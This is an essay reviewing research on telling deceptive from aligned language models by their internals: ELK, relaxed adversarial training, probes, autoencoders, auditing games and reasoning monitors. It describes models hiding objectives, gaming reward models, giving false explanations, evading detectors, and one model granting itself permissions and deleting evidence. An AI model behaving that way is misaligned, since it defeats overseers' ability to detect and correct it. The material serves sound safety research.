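The theoretical case dates mostly from 2022 to 2024, and later experiments have tested parts of it. Hubinger said in his talk that the language models of the time lacked situational awareness. Santos-Grueiro cites reports that more recent models adapt their behaviour during assessments. These reports make it riskier to assume that developers will finish shaping a model's goals before it can recognise a test, though they don't prove that the models understand their training.

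Other results bear on which motives are really competing. Højmark and colleagues found that models generally sided more with the grader as reinforcement learning went on. This somewhat supports Carlsmith's point that training can use a model's knowledge of what earns reward without giving it a long-term goal. It doesn't show whether a model that seeks reward today would later become a schemer. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* reports that models' preferences shift with context, which fits many local habits better than a single fixed goal, though future models trained on longer projects could differ.

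Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can behave well on ordinary prompts but badly on prompts that resemble its training data. The tie-breakers can therefore favour a narrow, conditional rule over the one developers hoped for. But those models had learned from examples of bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't test deceptive alignment, which is supposed to arise when training rewards only good behaviour. *Training Natural Schemers* studied a model built to show signs of scheming, which helps researchers understand what a schemer does but not how often ordinary training would produce one.

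None of these experiments measures the size of the gap between the classes. To measure it, researchers would have to run ordinary training many times and identify the motive each run produced, which they could not do from outputs alone.

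## What a distinguishing signal must do

To identify the motive that a training run has produced, or to steer training towards a different one, developers need a distinguishing signal, meaning one that takes different values for classes of model that tie on an output-only signal. The simplest way to use it in training is to add it to the loss as a penalty:

total = loss + k × penalty,

where the developer picks k to set how much the penalty counts. If two models have the same loss, the one with the smaller penalty has the smaller total.

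The argument about output-only signals implies five requirements:

1. The signal must depend on something besides the model's outputs on the training distribution, such as its outputs on new inputs or its internals.
2. It must differ between the classes even when their outputs are the same.
3. It must favour the class that the developers intend.
4. It must go on doing so when training optimises against it, which means changing the weights in whatever way improves the signal.
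5. It must not cost so much capability or money that developers leave it out.

New inputs can be enough to tell such models apart if the models can't recognise the inputs as a test. If they can, Santos-Grueiro argues that evaluators need information beyond inputs and outputs, such as signals from inside the model.

The fourth requirement is harder to meet when developers use the signal as a training penalty than when they use it to check a finished model once. The check only has to work on models trained without the signal, while the penalty has to work on models that training has adjusted, perhaps for millions of steps, to make that penalty small. Training many models and keeping the one that scores best on the signal is a milder form of the same pressure.

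### Penalties in the shape-and-colour example

Suppose the developer wants the shape-only model. All three models have zero loss, so a penalty on the weights can choose between them. The table compares the two earlier measures of simplicity with a penalty on w₂ alone.

| Penalty | Shape only (1, 0) | Colour only (0, 1/3) | Mixed (0.1, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of non-zero weights | 1 | 1 | 2 |
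| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| w₂² | 0 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The number of non-zero weights depends on the model's internals, but it is the same for the shape-only and colour-only models, so it can't separate them. The sum of squares favours the mixed model. Only the penalty on w₂ picks out the shape-only model, because (1, 0) is the only pair of weights that makes both the loss and the penalty zero.

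This works because we know that w₂ carries colour. If we add a second colour input, which also equals 3s on every training object and has its own unpenalised weight w₃, the penalty pulls w₂ back to zero. The weights w₁ and w₃ then change just as w₁ and w₂ did with one colour input. Training from zero therefore ends at (0.1, 0, 0.3), where the penalty is zero but colour again supplies nine tenths of the output.

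If the developer had trained the same model without the penalty, all three weights would have moved along the direction (1, 3, 3) and ended at about (0.053, 0.158, 0.158). Colour would then supply about 95% of the output, and anyone who checked w₂ would see that the model used colour. Penalising w₂ during training is nearly useless, because it reduces reliance on colour only from 95% to 90% while driving w₂ to zero, so w₂ no longer reveals that reliance.

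Penalising w₃ as well would lead to the shape-only model, but the developer would have to know that the second colour input exists. In a large network, the same information can travel by many routes that nobody has listed.

A penalty can make a model less capable. If the shape sensor fails on one object in ten and reads zero, the colour-only model still gets those objects right, but the shape-only model returns zero for all of them. A penalty strong enough to keep both colour weights near zero therefore makes the model wrong on a tenth of the objects. A developer whose competitors use colour might decide to drop the penalty.

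### Two reporters with the same score

In the shape-and-colour example, we could read the answer off the weights. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, look for a distinguishing signal when nobody knows what the weights mean. They wrote the report at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses to make its predictions but does not output.

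Their example is a vault that holds a diamond and is full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. A model called the predictor receives the view from a camera and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best. But tampering with the camera can produce a video that looks as good as one produced by stopping a thief.

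To predict what a rigged camera will show, the predictor has to account for the rigging. So developers add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in harder ones.

Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point with the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe. The two give the same answer whenever people are right, so they have the same loss on correctly labeled training cases. If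 people mislabel some cases, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

The difference matters when a plan fools people, because the translator then reports that the diamond is gone while the simulator reports that it is safe.

Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works however the predictor represents the world. They therefore reject a method as soon as they can describe one possible predictor, even an unlikely one, for which it would fail. Their counterexamples show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how well it would work on a typical network.

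### Why better training cases are not enough

The reversed object could distinguish a model that relied on shape from one that relied on colour because the developer could give the right answer. In the vault example, the reporters would give different answers only in cases that people get wrong.

One way around this is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the case. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that someone could think of. If the operator exploits number 9 and an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90, the observer will miss the tampering, and so will a reporter that simulates the observer. But training could produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough person who checks all hundred flaws. That reporter would match the operator's labels at least as often as the translator would, and it would still miss an attack based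 on physics that no human understands.

AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, but gradient descent may find useful facts with much less compute than any process that also has to explain them. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold might take far less compute to train than one that also explains why they fold that way. Another idea is to search automatically for the picture of the world that gives people the best predictions and have them adopt it. That picture might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, so people could only use it to label the video.

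### Five penalties and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues conclude that training also needs a penalty based on how the reporter works. They try five.

Penalising complexity favours the translator for some predictors and the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter, for others. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, so its size depends only on people. The translator only needs to define each human concept in the predictor's terms, so its size depends on the predictor. If the predictor represents a room as solid objects, counting the people in it is easy. If it represents the room as atoms or fields, the translation is longer, with no obvious limit on its length, and the translator can become more complex than the simulator.

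**Computation.** Training could penalize computation, because the simulator has to work through its model of human reasoning to answer even one question, while the translator may only have to look something up. This penalty has a similar weakness, since looking something up in a predictor with 10¹³ variables could take a lot of work. But the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, and simulating a person's best effort at a very hard problem takes a lot of computation. The penalty fails only if the training cases are easy enough to simulate with little computation. Christiano and colleagues consider this much more promising than their earlier ideas, and leave open whether a clever choice of training cases could make it work.

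Developers could penalise a reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it waits for. The predictor computes the video last, so the simulator has to wait for it, while the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out what happens to the diamond. The penalty fails when a robber first rigs the camera so well that nobody could ever notice, then takes the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, what people will believe is settled, but whether the diamond will be stolen is not. A reporter could answer that the diamond is safe as soon as it finds that either the diamond is safe or people will think it is. It would then answer sooner than the translator and report that a stolen diamond is safe.

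**Working with many predictors.** Training can penalise a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. A translator might check for the diamond by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would give nonsense with almost any other predictor. A simulator works with a great many predictors because it needs only the actions and the video. But it can get around the penalty by including a description of the predictor it was trained with and giving nonsense answers when attached to any other. This adds little complexity if the predictor is short to describe, as a simulation of very many atoms under a few physical laws would be. As with the second colour input, the penalty drops to its minimum and the reporter's answers stay the same.

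People could look for inconsistency by comparing a reporter's answers across many cases. If two cases are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions it only there is probably a simulator. The counterexample is a reporter that gives whatever answers look consistent under the checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists and can take less computation than honest translation when the predictor is large enough, though they call this argument "very far from watertight".

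All five must produce a model that runs about as fast and predicts about as well as one trained without a reporter, while adding only a little computation to training. Otherwise, developers under competitive pressure would use the model without a reporter.

Finding the translator is similar to choosing between motives. Christiano and colleagues expect techniques for finding it to also help against deceptive alignment, because both tasks need a penalty that is lower for an honest model than for another model with the same loss.

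### Penalising what a model would do

Developers could also penalise what a model would do in situations that training can't reproduce, without first identifying its motive. Hubinger develops this idea, which he credits to Christiano, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). The aim is a model that never acts unacceptably. Honest mistakes and doing nothing useful both count as acceptable, which is meant to make the standard much easier to meet than good performance in every situation.

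If a model could not tell training from deployment, ordinary testing would go some way towards this. Suppose that it acts unacceptably at random, with the same unknown probability at every step, and that we start out considering every probability equally likely. After n acceptable steps in training, the chance of at least one unacceptable step in the next m is

m / (n + m + 1).

With a million steps in training and 10,000 in deployment, this is about 1%. With a million in each, it is about 50%.

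A deceptive model doesn't misbehave at random. Hubinger gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody has found. The model can easily check two proposed factors by multiplying them, but developers can't write the input that would expose the model. Somebody may publish the factors years later, when the model is in use, and it could then misbehave.

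In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary, usually another model, has to find an actual input that makes the model misbehave. Hubinger's "relaxed" version asks only for a description of one, called a pseudo-input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then examines the model's internals and estimates two probabilities:

penalty = P(such an input occurs in deployment) × P(the model acts unacceptably, given such an input).

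The adversary looks for the description with the largest penalty. If the factors have a 1% chance of appearing and the overseer is 95% sure the model would then misbehave, the penalty is 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095. An adversary that had to supply a real input would find nothing, so the penalty would be zero.

The overseer in this proposal is a group of people, or an automated equivalent, who can consult the model to access whatever it knows. This is circular, because a deceptive model could give bad advice to the people overseeing it. Hubinger suggests consulting an earlier saved version that the developers still trust. If something goes wrong, the developers can search the saved versions for the point where it started and retrain from just before it.

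The proposal also assumes that the overseer's estimates are accurate for inputs nobody can produce, and that the overseer is hard to fool even though training rewards the model for getting a low penalty. A deceptive model that had learned what the overseer counts as unacceptable could misbehave only where it expected the overseer to see nothing wrong. Hubinger's safeguard is that the overseer starts out uncertain, so a model it can't understand gets a high penalty by default.

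That safeguard makes it harder to meet the condition Hubinger considers most critical. A model must exist that is both capable enough to compete and transparent enough for the overseer to be confident in it, and training must be able to find it. Developers might inspect the model after training, reward it for being easy to inspect, or design the network so that its parts have known roles. If none of this makes a capable model transparent enough, he writes, the proposal has little chance of working. Relaxed adversarial training therefore specifies what a method of reading internals would have to achieve, without supplying such a method.

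### Where ARC's research stands

The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) describes most of the methods in the 2021 report as alternatives that ARC is no longer pursuing. The problem remains open, and a 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog still gives it as an example of a task that is hard to supervise.

ARC now tries to explain mechanically why a network behaves as it does, and to use the explanation to predict what the network will do elsewhere. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this approach to the vault, aiming to distinguish cases where the predictor predicts that the diamond will stay from cases where it predicts that someone will make the diamond appear to stay. Both cases produce the same video, but for different reasons, and an explanation of the usual reason could be used to detect when the reason is different.

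The other application is close to Hubinger's penalty. *Low Probability Estimation*, a post by a former ARC researcher, considers developers who can afford to run a model on only 10,000 inputs. If it does something catastrophic on one input in a million, they have about a 1% chance of seeing this happen even once. An estimate based on the model's internals would not have to wait for a failure. One ARC researcher's account of the current plan, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, has four steps:

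1. Monitor training to detect structure as it appears in the model.
2. Use that structure to improve a mechanical estimate of the model's behaviour.
3. Combine the estimate with a description of the likely inputs to get a safety-relevant quantity, such as the probability of a catastrophic failure.
4. Optimise the model against that probability.

The last step makes this a training signal as well as a check, so the estimate has to stay accurate while the model is trained to lower it. A flawed estimate could fall to zero while the danger remained, as the penalty on w₂ did.

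In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano worries that training could produce models that seek reward or scheme, and he sees no way to structure training on behaviour so that it penalises either. ARC's approach depends on two conjectures. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising pattern they have found. The second, which he thinks is less likely than not, is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. If that is true, gradient descent could search for explanations as it searches for networks.

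Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. In 2021, he put the chance that the worst-case problem could be solved at perhaps 50%, but that estimate had no deadline and concerned a different goal, so comparing the two doesn't show how much his confidence has changed. He also thinks that if the new plan fails, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

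The published tests use much simpler models than those the plan is meant for. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) reports experiments on language models with one to four layers. The Alignment Research Center has also started a public contest to improve its estimates for small, untrained networks with random weights.

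## Signals that read a model's internals

In 2022, Hubinger said in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that nobody knew how to extract a goal or a world model from a network, and that transparency was the missing tool. Researchers now have several ways to read the internals of large language models, though all of them attempt much less than ARC's plan does. Most turn some of a network's activations into a number, a label or a sentence. A signal must depend on more than outputs to distinguish models that behave alike. All of these methods meet that requirement, but some still don't distinguish such models.

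### Probes

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes early probes that tested whether a layer's activations contained the length of a sentence or the grammatical categories of its words. To look for deception, researchers could collect activations from when a model deceives someone and when it is honest, and train a probe to tell the two sets apart.

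The shape-and-colour example shows what a probe can miss. Network B, from earlier, has one hidden unit that holds the shape value and another that holds the colour value:

B: output = 1 × shape unit + 0 × colour unit
C: output = 0 × shape unit + 1/3 × colour unit.

A new network, C, has the same two hidden units, but its output depends only on colour. Its hidden activations match the other network's for every object, so any probe on that layer gives the same reading for both. A probe for colour finds it in both networks, although only C uses it. Barez and colleagues warn researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

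A probe's training data can also make its results misleading. Suppose researchers train a probe for colour on ordinary training objects, whose colour value is always three times their shape value. The probe could read the shape unit and multiply by three. It would be perfectly accurate on those objects even if the network had no colour unit, so researchers could wrongly conclude that the network represents colour. Only a reversed object would reveal the mistake, and a developer who had one could already separate the models by their outputs.

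This problem is harder for a probe for motives, because it needs labelled examples and nobody knows the true motive of an ordinary model. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models they train to have a particular hidden behaviour or goal. They have to hope that whatever works on these also works on ordinary models.

### Learned features and descriptions in words

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns its own list of things to look for, called features. It approximates each set of activations x as a sum,

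x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a fixed pattern of activations and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. Training rewards the autoencoder for an accurate sum in which almost every f is zero. Researchers then look at the inputs on which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "chemistry" or "criticism of governments".

Newer tools produce sentences about a model's internals. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a natural language autoencoder has two parts. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training adjusts both to minimise the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every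 claim in the description is true, and the same paper adds a training step to reduce unsupported claims.

A common objection to these tools is that their descriptions may only reflect the text the model is processing. If a user has been asking about the moon, a description that mentions the moon doesn't necessarily reveal anything about the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with four language models. Three versions of each were fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. All three versions then received the same message. The descriptions named the version's secret word at between 14% and 27% of the positions in the text. Since the text was identical, the differences between the descriptions must have come from the models.

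This is good evidence that such a tool can distinguish models by their internals. But a single secret word is much simpler than a motive, and the models' special training covered little besides that word.

### Interventions

In an intervention, we change an activation while the network is running and observe the effect on the output. Suppose we give networks B and C the ordinary object (1, 3) and change the colour unit from 3 to −3. Network B still returns 1, because it ignores that unit, but network C's output changes from 1 to −1. The intervention separates two networks that no probe on this layer could separate, and it does not require a reversed object. That could be valuable when nobody can produce the input that would expose a model, such as convincing proof that it is no longer in training.

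To do this in a language model, researchers have to know which activations to change. They often use steering, in which they add a fixed pattern to the activations. The pattern is usually the difference between the activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, such as prompts with honest and dishonest replies.

Steering can also create the behaviour it is meant to reveal. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) steered models towards honesty and found that the models often reported misalignment they did not have. The steering caused these false reports, so they were poor evidence of how the models behave without steering.

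Another method calculates the gradient, which is how much the output would change if one part of the input changed slightly. In the two-weight model from the beginning, the gradient for each feature is its weight, so it is 1 for shape and 0 for colour in the shape-only model, and 0 for shape and 1/3 for colour in the colour-only model. We could get the same numbers by trying a slightly different object. We can't change a word by a tiny amount, so for language models researchers compute the gradient from the network's weights.

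### An audit for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective that researchers had put into a language model. The target model exploited flaws in reward models, which imitate human raters during training. The researchers first trained it on invented documents that described about fifty such flaws, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films, encourage people to vote or give numbers with unnecessary decimal places. The target model learned to do these things to get higher scores. It also learned to hide the reason, because another supposed flaw was that reward models heavily penalize answers in which a model admits that training flaws affected it.

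Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams of people who investigated the model found the hidden objective. The teams' methods included looking at learned features, but with only four teams, we can't determine how much any one kind of access contributed.

AI agents can repeat the same audit many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could talk to the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Single agents tended to fixate on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic says the interpretability tools and the training data search were key to success. But it had also used this audit to develop the agents, so the success rates may not hold for other models.

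Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar target from Llama 3.3 70B, a publicly available model. At first, automated questioning exposed the model's objective. After they trained the model further to resist such questioning, it almost never worked, even when the questioner was given the objective in advance.

They then examined learned features. One of the twenty most active was active when the model added needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. It was also active on the invented documents, which suggests that the model had connected these very different habits with what it had read about reward models. In the original Llama model, the same feature mostly responded to scientific and technical text, such as chemical terms. The replication did not include auditors, and its creators are unsure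 whether the feature would have led anyone to the objective, since they already knew what they were looking for.

### How much do internals add to conversation?

*AuditBench* has 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

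With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the target's internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

Tools that read or changed a model's internals helped only when the target had been trained in certain ways. The table shows the average effect of five such tools.

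| How the target learned the behaviour | How it learned to conceal it | Change from conversation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Examples of replies that reveal nothing | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | Examples of replies that reveal nothing | Less than one point |
| Documents describing the behaviour | Examples of both good and bad replies | 3.5 points lower |
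| Conversations showing the behaviour | Examples of both good and bad replies | 3.8 points lower |

The tools helped with the easiest targets and made matters slightly worse with those that were better at concealment.

One of the easier targets was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone. It succeeded in 8 with learned features, which pointed to AI governance and criticism of governments, and in 14 with activation oracles. But it succeeded in 15 with a tool that only put words at the start of the target's replies. Another target always gave Anthropic's researchers positive feedback, but gave everyone else normal feedback. No tool that used the model's internals helped the agent discover this. Asking the model to write the user's side of the conversation worked in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, because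 the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

An agent can also fail to understand the right clue when a tool provides it. One target cheated at programming problems by writing code that only returned the answers the tests checked for. The learned features included one for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent in these experiments was Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents might make better use of the tools' output.

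Another reason for the modest results could be that conversation with a model already reveals a lot. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this by setting how well each model explained itself. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, each using one to four of ten listed facts. In one scenario, the model decides whether to break a safety policy, and its rule might be to do so if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk estimate is above 70. One group learned to state the real rule, another to state a false one that used different facts, and a third learned no explanation.

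An AI auditor saw ten decisions by a model and had to predict others. When the model explained itself truthfully, its explanation helped the auditor at least as much as any tool that used the model's internals. When the explanation was false or missing, gradients raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while learned features and several other tools gave no reliable benefit. Gradients probably helped more because they tracked which facts the decision depended on. The other tools, like probes, were limited because they mostly reflected which facts were present and what their values were.

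Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let I be the information, in nats, that a tool's reading gives about the model's decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from the input, the earlier decisions and the explanation. For an auditor who makes the best possible use of everything available,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2).

A gain of 5 percentage points therefore requires at least 0.005 nats. If the explanation already gives the rule, I is zero and even a perfect reading adds nothing, so tests on models that explain themselves freely and honestly can't show whether a tool would help with a deceptive one.

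### The same behaviour can be easy or hard to read

Researchers deliberately gave all these targets their behaviours, usually by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which may leave unusually clear traces. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with 61 small models. They used three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the topic was military. They taught each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, usually to within six percentage points.

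The models still differed greatly in how well activation oracles, steering and two other tools could reveal the quirk. No training method always made the quirk easiest or hardest to find. It was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into a model's normal training instead of adding it afterwards. It was usually much harder still to find in a further set of models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

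These models behave alike for roughly the same reason, yet the tools give different results. When a tool finds nothing, the model may have no hidden behaviour, or it may have learned the behaviour in a way that the tool detects poorly. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical models, where the ease with which auditors could find a test model's behaviour correlated with measures of how realistic the model was.

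Testing the tools on behaviour that nobody planted would be better, but then nobody knows the true cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Would this change your answer?* by asking for predictions. In one case, the model Gemma 3 read a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, its answer was that randomNum(10, 2) returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returned numbers from 2 to 11. After the investigators renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

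They collected many such cases and asked an AI predictor whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some predictors saw only the conversation, and others could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. None of the three tools improved the predictions. The result was the same with predictors from three companies and after another AI model spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

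The readings usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. For changes that did affect the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's readings contained an explicit causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues did not allow interventions, because a predictor that could change the prompt or the activations might run the experiment it was supposed to predict. Their result is therefore about reading activations, and interventions may do better. Predicting everyday mistakes is also a different task from finding a hidden goal.

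### Many explanations of one small network

Even complete access to a network may not show which method it uses to compute a function. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second 0, or the first is 0 and the second 1.

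Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a simple logical step, such as "and" or "or", to every unit. On average, 535.8 interpretations fitted a circuit's activations perfectly, for a total of about 45,500.

They also worked in the opposite direction, taking two known methods for computing XOR and searching for units whose values matched the intermediate steps of each. They tested every match by intervention, changing values in the network and checking that the output changed as it should under that method. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method. Although interventions could show that a unit mattered in network C, they couldn't determine which of the two methods the XOR network used.

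As the number of units per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of interpretations but didn't solve the problem.

Méloux and colleagues respond pragmatically to their own result, suggesting that an explanation may not need to be the only valid one if it lets people predict or control what the network does. This works well for XOR, because the function has only four possible inputs and every perfect explanation gives the same answers for all of them. It works less well for motives. "The model wants to help" and "the model wants to seem helpful until it is safe to stop" could both fit every activation and intervention that researchers have tested, yet make opposite predictions about deployment. Researchers would then be unable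 to choose between explanations of one model, just as they could not choose between models by their outputs.

This may not happen in practice, because these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and a method that fails to identify a unique circuit could still distinguish two very different motives. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks should show why. They found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

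### Inspecting, choosing and training

Developers can use a reading of a model's internals in three ways, each of which puts more pressure on the reading than the last. The mildest is to inspect a finished model and look into anything suspicious. For example, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself permissions it didn't have and then removed the evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that descriptions of the model's activations characterised the deletion as an attempt to avoid detection. This reading is evidence about the motive, which the action alone doesn't reveal, since deleting files could also be ordinary tidying. If the reading is wrong, people can find out by investigating further.

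Developers can also use a reading to choose among several models. As with a honeypot, discarding every model the reading flags can greatly reduce the share that are deceptive. But applying the same reading again doesn't help, because the deceptive models that remain are the ones it misses. If developers instead keep changing their training method until a model passes, they may end up with a method that produces hard-to-read motives. This is a practical concern because Szablewski and colleagues found that training methods can affect how readable a behaviour is without making it much less common.

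Training on the reading, by adding it to the loss as a penalty, creates the most pressure. Suppose the developer of network C wants it to stop using colour and penalises the size of the value in its colour unit. Training could lower the penalty by making the network rely on shape instead. But it could also make the colour unit's value a hundred times smaller and the weight applied to it a hundred times larger. The network would then give the same output for every object, with a reading a hundred times lower. Both changes lower the penalty, so the penalty alone doesn't determine which one happens.

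Hubinger's warning about retraining a model that fails a honeypot also applies here, because training on a reading of a model's internals may change the reading without changing the motive. When researchers trained models against detectors in experiments, some models stopped misbehaving, while others kept misbehaving in ways the detectors no longer picked up.

Hubinger's relaxed adversarial training is a way of training on internals, so he doesn't reject the idea altogether. But it requires an overseer that is hard to fool and a capable model that the overseer can understand. In network C, an overseer that penalises whatever it can't understand would penalise any hidden unit whose role it couldn't establish, including the tiny colour unit. No tool tested so far comes close to meeting these two conditions for a large language model.

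Developers could also keep one reading out of training and use it only for inspection, much as they hold back some examples to test for memorisation. But if they retrained the model whenever that reading looked bad, they would gradually select models that pass it.

### Is written reasoning a view of the inside?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is also an output and may not show how they reach the answer. A deceptive model can write the same reasoning an aligned model would, and if it does, training on outputs still cannot choose between them.

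Training can separate what a model does from the reason it gives. Zhong and colleagues trained models to follow one rule and confidently state another. In the replication of Anthropic's audit, the target model said before its final training that it gave probabilities in an odd format because of flaws in reward models. Afterwards, it said the format was "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful", though it still exploited the supposed flaws.

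Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to solve the task. A model does a limited amount of computation for each word, so it may have to write out a long calculation or plan. If so, some of the steps that lead to the answer must appear in the text, although the model could still leave out why it chose the plan. For easy tasks, the model can do all the computation in its activations, so its written explanation need not match how it reached the answer.

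Reading a model's internals has already revealed information that its text omits. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used natural language autoencoders to find cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one. Karvonen and colleagues applied their method to models that write out their reasoning, and found behaviour whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible text.

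Text that reveals a bad motive is therefore much stronger evidence of deception than text that reveals none is of alignment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deceptive model writes a suspicious remark on 1% of tasks and an aligned model does so on 0.01%. One such remark multiplies the odds of deception against alignment by 100. One task without a remark lowers those odds by only about 1%, but a thousand such tasks would divide them by about 21,000, so a long record without suspicious remarks could be very reassuring.

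That reassurance depends on the rate staying at 1%. If a grader reads the reasoning and penalises suspicious remarks, training can push the rate towards zero without changing the motive, and a clean record is then almost no evidence about the motive. This is the main argument for keeping written reasoning out of the training signal. Even that may not protect the reasoning completely, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training on the answer could still change the written reasoning.
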